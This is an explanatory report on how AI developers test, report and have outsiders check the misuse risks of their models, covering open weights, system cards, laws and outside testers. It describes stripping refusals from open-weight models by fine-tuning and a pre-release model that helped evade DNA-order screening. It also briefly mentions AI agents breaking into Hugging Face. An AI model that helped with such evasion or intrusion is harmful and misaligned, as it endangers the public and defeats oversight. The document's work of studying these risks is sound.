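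A pause by one company might achieve little if its customers moved to a less careful rival. But the old pledge mattered most when competition was close, because a company with a large lead loses little by pausing. The pledge also gave Anthropic a strong reason to finish its safeguards on time. Anthropic itself would have to judge whether it had a significant lead, at a time when a pause could be very expensive.

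In August, OpenAI held back training for weeks despite strong competitors, and still released Astra soon afterwards. That suggests a company can pause for a few weeks even without a large lead over its competitors. It doesn't show that a company could pause for six months, which it might need to do if it had no idea how to make a model safe.

thezvi thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made what look like good decisions about releases, but he no longer expects either to apply its thresholds literally. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model.

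California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers another reason to keep their commitments vague, because a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause. A regulator could fine a company for breaking a promise to pause, but would struggle to prove that a company had failed to consider pausing.

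## What changes when a model's weights are published?

A model's weights are its parameters. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and change it, so the developer gives up control of the computers that run the model. Anthropic had that control when it found that its biological classifiers weren't running on its contractors' platforms, so it could fix the problem. Developers call a model with published weights open-weight. GPT-6.2 and Claude are closed models, which people can use but not download.

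Most safeguards stop working once a model's weights are published. When people run the model on their own computers, the developer can't screen their requests with a classifier, see what they ask or ban them. The model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless".

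Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't take them back. One edition of a small open-weight model, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, was downloaded almost 137,000 times in one month, according to its download page. NIST suggests that platforms hosting models should monitor for misuse, which might slow the spread of modified versions but can't affect copies that people already have.

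A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk. The developer needs to know what the model could do after someone hostile has modified it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Researchers had known since at least 2023 that further training, or fine-tuning, can remove a model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a pre-release test they called malicious fine-tuning. The developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, then measures how dangerous it has become. They used the test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025.

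The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its general abilities stayed about the same.

They then trained the model to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and kept the hardest set for the final test. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

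| gpt-oss after hostile training | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3, on OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Compared with human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at correcting faulty procedures | Not compared |

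The written-answer test shows why refusal rates can mislead. The ordinary gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused the questions, which were about creating biological threats. After the hostile training, it scored above the expert baseline of 20%. In four other biology tests run with SecureBio, the modified model scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

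The cyber training achieved little. Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which training on a few hundred puzzles was unlikely to fix.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but didn't significantly advance what models could do, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The evidence supports that conclusion fairly well. The researchers didn't give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and therefore overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they used simple supporting software and small training sets, so a determined attacker might get more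 out of gpt-oss than they did.

The result is weak evidence about newer models. Hostile training couldn't make gpt-oss good at hacking because the underlying model was poor at long tasks, and developers have since made models much better at them.

### Who has followed the method

Malicious fine-tuning doesn't seem to have become standard practice. Meta left it out when it assessed an earlier open-weight model, Code World Model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But a novice can download a version from which an expert has removed the refusals. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

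The model card for Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, contains no such test either. The model has 30 billion parameters and runs on a powerful home computer. Meta rated its risk in chemistry and biology "moderate or lower" after running several benchmarks and testing the obstacles that attackers face. A table in the card compares four of the benchmark results with those of two similarly sized models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, and the much larger Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

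| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |

Meta reasons that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is no better than models of its size, such as Gemma and Qwen, and weaker than larger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3. The comparison with Gemma and Qwen is the stronger one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people could run it at home, let alone retrain it. An attacker who can't run or retrain Kimi K3 might still be able to do both with Muse Glimmer.

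Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cyber risk rating of "moderate or lower" instead of measuring the risk. Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Meta's closed model Muse Spark, which had received that rating in cybersecurity. The inference is reasonable for a small model derived from a larger one, provided that nobody trains the small one specifically for hacking, a condition that malicious fine-tuning would test.

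Meta's next open-weight release may be harder to justify. Meta plans to follow Muse Glimmer with an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the original Muse Spark reached Meta's "high" risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that only the safeguards reduced its rating to "moderate or lower". If the open version has similar abilities, Meta can't rely on safeguards to reduce the risk, because users can remove them.

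Meta could try to reduce the model's dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights, but there is little evidence that this works. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biological data. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data hadn't been cut in the same way. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the government on telecommunications, also found that the relative effectiveness of different safeguards was poorly understood.

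Other developers disclose less than Meta. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed evidence that companies had published by 3 June 2026. It found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk tests for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3. The Chinese company Z.ai reported that its model GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding software flaws, but presented the score as a measure of skill, not risk. The review didn't cover Moonshot or Xiaomi, another Chinese developer of open-weight models.

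These developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, but people deciding whether to host or restrict DeepSeek V4 can't rely on tests they haven't seen. The Chinese developers face different incentives, since China has no binding national rules that explicitly address the most severe risks of advanced AI.

### What government institutes have measured

Governments have filled part of this gap. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026). A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, then called CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

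The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the institutes' results on two tests, ExploitBench and the simulated company network The Last Ones. The institutes tested the leading US models with the public service's safeguards switched off.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited for full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
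| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the US models, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Moonshot couldn't ban that attacker, although the target might notice the failed attempts.

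Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from helping with exploits and attacks. There were no refusals for an attacker to remove, so the scores already reflect what anyone could get from the model. The scores are still a lower limit on the risk, because an attacker could train the model further or give it better software.

The institutes' assessment covered only cybersecurity, and they published it after Moonshot had released the weights. They could use it to warn hospitals and banks, but it came too late to influence Moonshot's decision to release the weights. A government would need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its weights are published.

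### The moving baseline

OpenAI and Meta both justified publishing weights partly by pointing to what was already available. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, urged NIST to adopt this standard, known as marginal risk, when it commented on NIST's first draft. The group argued that stricter standards would burden open-weight models without reducing the danger, and that duties to monitor or withdraw a model are incompatible with open release.

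The Alliance also pointed to the benefits of open weights, which can include security. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on closed ones had misclassified their work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News, but Anthropic did not sign it.

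Critics object that the baseline rises with every release, so small increases add up. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem for open-weight models and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

To test both positions, suppose that criminal gangs attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, and 1% of attempts succeed with the tools of 2021. Developers then publish eight models in turn, each raising the success rate by half a percentage point.

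| Best open-weight model | Success rate | Successes a year | Added by the latest release | Added since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2 | – | – |
| First | 1.5% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Eighth | 5% | 10 | 1 | 8 |

Suppose the fourth model is already public and another developer has a new model that is equally useful to the gangs. Withholding the new model would prevent no attacks, because the gangs would use the fourth model instead. A rule that allowed at most three added successes since 2021 would still block it, depriving honest users of its benefits. The advocates are right about this case, as long as the new model isn't cheaper to run or easier to retrain than the fourth.

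Suppose every developer follows a rule that a release may add at most one successful attack a year to the number possible with what is already available. All eight models pass, and the number of successful attacks a year rises from 2 to 10. The critics are right about this case, because every developer's calculation is correct but nobody has to justify the eight additional attacks. A developer could even release a model that adds three successful attacks a year without breaking the rule, by publishing weaker versions first.

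A fixed limit would stop the series only if every developer obeyed it. If seven companies held back and an eighth published, the seven would prevent nothing from then on. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column from July 2026, similarly argues that banning Chinese open-weight models would be futile because nobody could enforce the ban. Holding back still delays release. If a developer withholds the fifth model and a rival publishes an equivalent model six months later, the delay prevents half an attack on average and gives defenders six months to prepare.

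The choice of baseline can also hide a large increase in risk. Suppose a closed model would give gangs a 5% chance of success, but only 2% of them can get past its safeguards. The average success rate across all gangs is then about 1.1%. An open-weight model that gives every gang a 4% chance is weaker than the closed one, yet publishing it would raise the average to about 4%. A developer therefore can't treat a closed model's full abilities as already available. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 avoided this mistake to the extent that it relied on o3 being below the High level, an absolute standard.

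Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's decision will change, but only a fixed baseline shows how much danger has accumulated and when publication should stop. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers widen access in tiers, based on demonstrated safety rather than precedent. For example, a developer could first offer a model through its own service, then publish the weights once it has seen how people try to misuse it.

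The fixed baseline becomes more important as open-weight models approach the thresholds at which closed ones need strong safeguards. The UK institute has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because the general gap may not apply to Astra's cyber skills. OpenAI's safeguards on Astra wouldn't reliably stop a gang that had downloaded an equally capable open-weight model.

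## What do companies report about these measurements?

Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from documents the companies write. A hospital choosing an AI supplier, or an official worried about biological weapons, usually can't repeat the tests, so they have to judge from the document whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion.

### System cards, risk reports and filings

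| Document | When it appears | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | Usually with a model's release | Tests, safeguards and risk ratings for one model or a few related ones | Customers, researchers, journalists |
| Risk report | Every few months | Threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk across the company's models | The public, staff, the board |
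| Compliance document | When a legal duty begins or changes | How the company's practices meet the law | Regulators, lawyers, critics |
| Regulatory filing | When the law requires it, or after an incident | Risk assessments and incident details, some of them confidential | The regulator |

Companies typically publish a system card on the day they release a model, so outside readers can criticize the release decision but seldom influence it. The card also covers only one model at one point in time.

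Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, plus any internal ones that pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. For each threat, Anthropic has to set out the evidence and safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks and disclose where its practice departed from the previous report. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers hadn't been running on its contractors' platforms, which wouldn't have fit well in a system card about one new model.

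Anthropic's August Risk Report described the company as of 15 July. A model released the next day might not appear in a Risk Report until February 2027, though Anthropic promises a separate analysis of any model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. The August report also leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, so readers have to look in Anthropic's system cards for its evidence on cyber misuse. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

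OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a compliance document. Anthropic also deals with California's law in separate documents, because its own policy doesn't adopt any legal definition of catastrophic risk. These documents describe duties and procedures, so a reader still needs a system card or risk report for test results. (Companies also publish threat-intelligence reports, which concern misuse they detect after release.)

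A report can change after reviewers have assessed it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research, then wrote an updated review because it expected the public version to be different. It helps to check which version of a report a review covers before citing it.

### What a reader needs to check a claim

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and compare it to medicine's reporting guidelines for clinical trials. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

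These are the parts that matter most for checking a claim about misuse:

| Information | What STREAM asks for | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The ability and the threat that the test relates to | Whether the test is relevant |
| Sample item | One question with an answer | Whether the test requires recall or planning |
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | Whether the results apply to the released model |
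| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and other methods used | Whether an attacker could get a higher score |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, how the company recruited them and how they scored | Whether a score of 60% is alarming |
| Uncertainty | Margins of error and the number of runs | Whether a difference is due to chance |
| Deciding score | Results that would rule the ability in or out | Whether any result would have changed the decision |
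| Reasoning | How the evidence leads to the conclusion, and who disagreed | Which tests the conclusion depends on |

The deciding score is especially important because a company that publishes a score of 70% without having said what it would do at 60% or 80% can call almost any result acceptable. STREAM therefore also covers whether the company recorded in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong. Another criterion is how long staff had to interpret the results before release, since people working to a launch date are more likely to miss something.

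STREAM assesses how well a company describes a test, not how good the test is. A company could get full marks for fully describing a useless benchmark, although readers could then see that it was useless. The first version also doesn't grade reports of red-teaming or of trials with volunteers. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard could be extended to cybersecurity fairly easily.

### Applying the checklist to system cards

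Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose these reports partly because these were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reports its tests.

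All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

| Reported | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margins of error on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation for any test | No | No | No |
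| Specific conditions that would disprove the conclusion | No | No | No |

The Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria on any test, while the Claude report reached 11 of 23. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory procedures and 8 of 22 for a test with long written answers.

The o3 report could have seriously misled readers by not warning that the format OpenAI used for the virology test might have reached its ceiling. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress, but it had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, required the models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended one only later, so the omission wasn't concealment.

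The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. This result looks much more worrying than an improvement over the previous Gemini. Their comparison is also flawed, because the experts took the harder format of the virology test.

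Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Publishing one question, with any dangerous details removed, would have made this clear and left the other 32 private.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a few more details that help readers interpret its results. For its 60-question test of hands-on biology knowledge, OpenAI gives enough figures for a reader to recalculate the score without the 16 questions that Astra refused or evaded. The recalculated score is 86%, which is above the warning level of 80%. But with only 44 questions left, the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 94%, so the score calculated this way isn't enough to tell whether Astra is above the warning level.

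OpenAI also says that laboratory studies with volunteers might eventually change its view that Astra could help novices. This partly describes what would disprove its conclusion, but to make the condition testable, OpenAI would have to specify a result, such as a maximum difference in success rates between volunteers with and without the model.

Companies could improve quickly by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one of the three reports from 2025. None of the reports met the other seven, which include giving example questions and stating the conditions under which the company would be wrong.

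### Grading the companies

Two assessments compare companies across a wider range of practices. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence, decided how to weight the indicators, and awarded grades from A to F, which the institute averaged. The table shows each company's overall grade, its average score out of 4.3, and its grades in the three areas most relevant to misuse.

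| Company | Overall | Average | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
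| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade is the best guide to the measurements in system cards. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials with volunteers, outside testing and bug bounties. No company got more than a C+. The information-sharing grade is a poorer guide because it also reflects a company's positions on regulation, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

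The overall grade covers matters that have little to do with misuse testing, such as military contracts. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means general agreement or a split between B and D. The institute's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Astra was released.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

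The imaginary company would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting limits on risk and tying measurable indicators to them. Companies can therefore fix much of their governance by copying others, but nobody in the industry has yet set a good example of how to connect measurements to acceptable risk.

Neither assessment measures how dangerous a company's models are. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it, and several frameworks have changed since. The index covers what companies do in practice, but it relies heavily on what they disclose. A careful company that publishes little could therefore score below a less careful one that publishes a lot. That penalty is reasonable for judging whether outsiders can trust a company's claims, but it makes the scores a poor guide to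 which models would be most useful to criminals.

### Late and missing reports

In the largest count of missing reports, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies published model-specific safety results for only 31 of these models, and for only nine at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

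The 3.6% figure needs careful interpretation because it covers releases back to 2021, when few companies anywhere published tests for dangerous abilities, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. It also counts results on toxicity or privacy, which don't measure weapons risks. More seriously, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, though the companies may have run such tests privately.

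American companies have also published reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its first model card, and explained that the early release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 the following month, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's reason is defensible if GPT-4.1 is less capable than models the company has already tested and reported on. Google's reason is less convincing, because people can misuse a publicly available model even if it is labeled experimental.

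In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The group claims this may have broken California law, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The accusation is not a regulator's finding, and loss of control is a separate risk from misuse, but the case shows how a company's published promise to report can become a legal problem for it.

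### What companies withhold

Some details would help attackers, so a responsible report has to leave them out. But omissions could also hide a weak test or an embarrassing failure, and readers can't tell why a detail is missing.

Anthropic's rules for removing text from its reports have changed over time. In its first trial of a risk report, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would directly increase misuse. It also removed commercially sensitive text if the public benefit of publishing it didn't justify the exposure. Anthropic repeated this rule for its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6.

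The current policy gives a non-exhaustive list of reasons for redaction: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, mark each one and try to give a brief reason. The wording on intellectual property no longer includes the comparison with public benefit, but outside reviewers must consider that balance when Anthropic uses them.

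Anthropic withheld an entire incident from its August 2026 Risk Report. In a review of part of the draft, Mythos 5 wrote that the incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair, according to TNW, but still left the incident out. In its February report, Anthropic had redacted a whole appendix, including the appendix's title, so readers couldn't tell what it covered.

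Companies sometimes show outside reviewers material that they withhold from the public. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version of the February report that included five passages Anthropic removed before publication. At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the complete reports and can raise concerns if they think the public version omits information that matters for judging the overall risk.

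Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. The ability to help with weapons doesn't count, so Anthropic could redact most of the evidence about a model that crosses its threshold for novel biological weapons and still not need an outside review unless the Trust requested one.

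McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave hazardous details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers would still have to trust the independent body, but it has less to gain than the company from reassuring them.

Most of the information on STREAM's checklist isn't hazardous. A sample virology question might help an attacker, and so might a detailed account of how evaluators got a model to perform at its best. But public safety is a poor reason for a company to leave out the margin of error, the number of test runs or the qualifications of the human experts, because those details wouldn't help an attacker.

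### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some of this reporting, but they divide it differently between the public and regulators.

| Law or code | For the public | For the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The framework, and a full report on each model by the time it goes on the market |
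| California's SB 53 | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A framework, on terms close to California's | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the binding EU AI Act. The model report required by the code must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also include random samples of test inputs and outputs. Reed and colleagues found no example questions or specific conditions of this kind in the public reports they studied, so the EU's AI Office may now receive evidence that other readers have never had.

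Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that sends the AI Office a vague report could therefore be fined, if the office has enough specialists to recognize the report's gaps.

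California relies more on publication. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

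SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction hid a dangerous detail or a bad result.

But a summary can satisfy the law without a sample question, a human baseline or a margin of error. It is also unclear what counts as breaking a framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so complaints like the Midas Project's are hard to judge. New York's law creates an office to oversee developers, gives them less time to report incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires companies to publish enough detail for outside experts to check their biology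 results.

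## Who outside the company checks the measurements?

Most readers of a company's report can't check whether it is right, even when a law requires the company to file it. Outsiders do the checking if the company allows them to use a model before its release or to look through its internal records.

### Four outside roles

These outsiders do four different jobs, with different access and funding.

| Role | What they do | Usual access | Who usually pays |
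|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Builds a test, which the company often runs and interprets | Whatever the test requires | The company |
| Independent tester | Tests what a new model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Pre-release versions for days or weeks, some with safeguards off | Varies; some nonprofits refuse payment |
| Government institute | Does similar tests, mainly for national security risks | Pre-release versions under voluntary agreements | Taxpayers |
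| Auditor | Checks whether the company follows its own framework | Internal documents, records and staff | The company, or the auditor's own funders |

One organization can have several of these roles. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped develop tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, according to an unofficial page of notes on those evaluations titled *SecureBio*. The nonprofit also tests OpenAI's models before release and is reviewing part of an Anthropic Risk Report.

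An outsider who builds a test has little control over how a company uses it. For example, OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology test on o3 in an easier format than SecureBio used.

An outside tester that refuses payment has one less reason to please the company, but it still depends on the company's goodwill for access to the model. METR, for example, takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies give it model access and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for.

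### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows what an independent tester can achieve in about three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
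| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its findings | 37 |

SecureBio tested versions of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. One had the biological classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own refusals. A "railfree" version had neither classifiers nor refusals, and others had the full safeguards planned for the public service. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods.

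The most important result came from a test of whether the model would help someone evade DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The railfree version scored 69.8%, so the safeguards were holding back a real ability. With the classifiers off, earlier models had refused every request in pre-release testing, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio wasn't reassured, because the same help could work for a harmful sequence.

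In every version with production safeguards, the classifiers blocked all the requests, so a test of only the finished product would have shown a perfect score. SecureBio found the weakness because OpenAI had let it test the model without the classifiers. The model's own refusals matter when a jailbreak gets past the classifiers or when OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. The early version would have refused about two of every 100 such requests that got past the classifiers.

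After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test with the classifiers off. OpenAI might have found the weakness without help, since it later disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak. But SecureBio's report came 18 days before the release, early enough for a repair and a second test. Because OpenAI knew by then which test the model had failed, a perfect score on new requests of a similar kind would be better evidence that the repair worked generally.

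Four days were enough to find this weakness because SecureBio had an automated test ready and the failure was very large. A few dozen attempts will distinguish a model that refuses 2% of requests from one that refuses all of them, but they could easily miss a jailbreak that works once in 500 attempts. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one with novices wouldn't fit into this schedule.

SecureBio has had less time for testing. It had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran its BioTIER refusal test on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group, so the low refusal rate it found came too late to inform that release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only four days after the final report, so a serious new problem in that report would have forced it to either rush a repair or delay the release.

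### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test models with the companies' consent. The US institute, now called CAISI, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these agreements, it would receive access to major new models before and after release.

The UK institute's work covers more than misuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on the day the release began, includes sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and of how well monitors can follow its reasoning.

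Two weeks after GPT-6.2's release, the institute also published its results from the Zero Energy practice network. Engadget notes that it had tested the models without the cyber safeguards in the public versions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with advice that organizations such as hospitals can follow even if they can't repeat the test, such as taking old systems offline and treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

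The US centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften or suppress its findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money. Outsiders can't tell who is right while the centre publishes nothing.

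In August, the White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). At first it didn't disclose the document, the measures or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The document was still unpublished in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company can still use secret tests to fix a model, but outsiders can't judge the quality of those tests or use them to decide whether to trust the model.

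### From testing models to auditing companies

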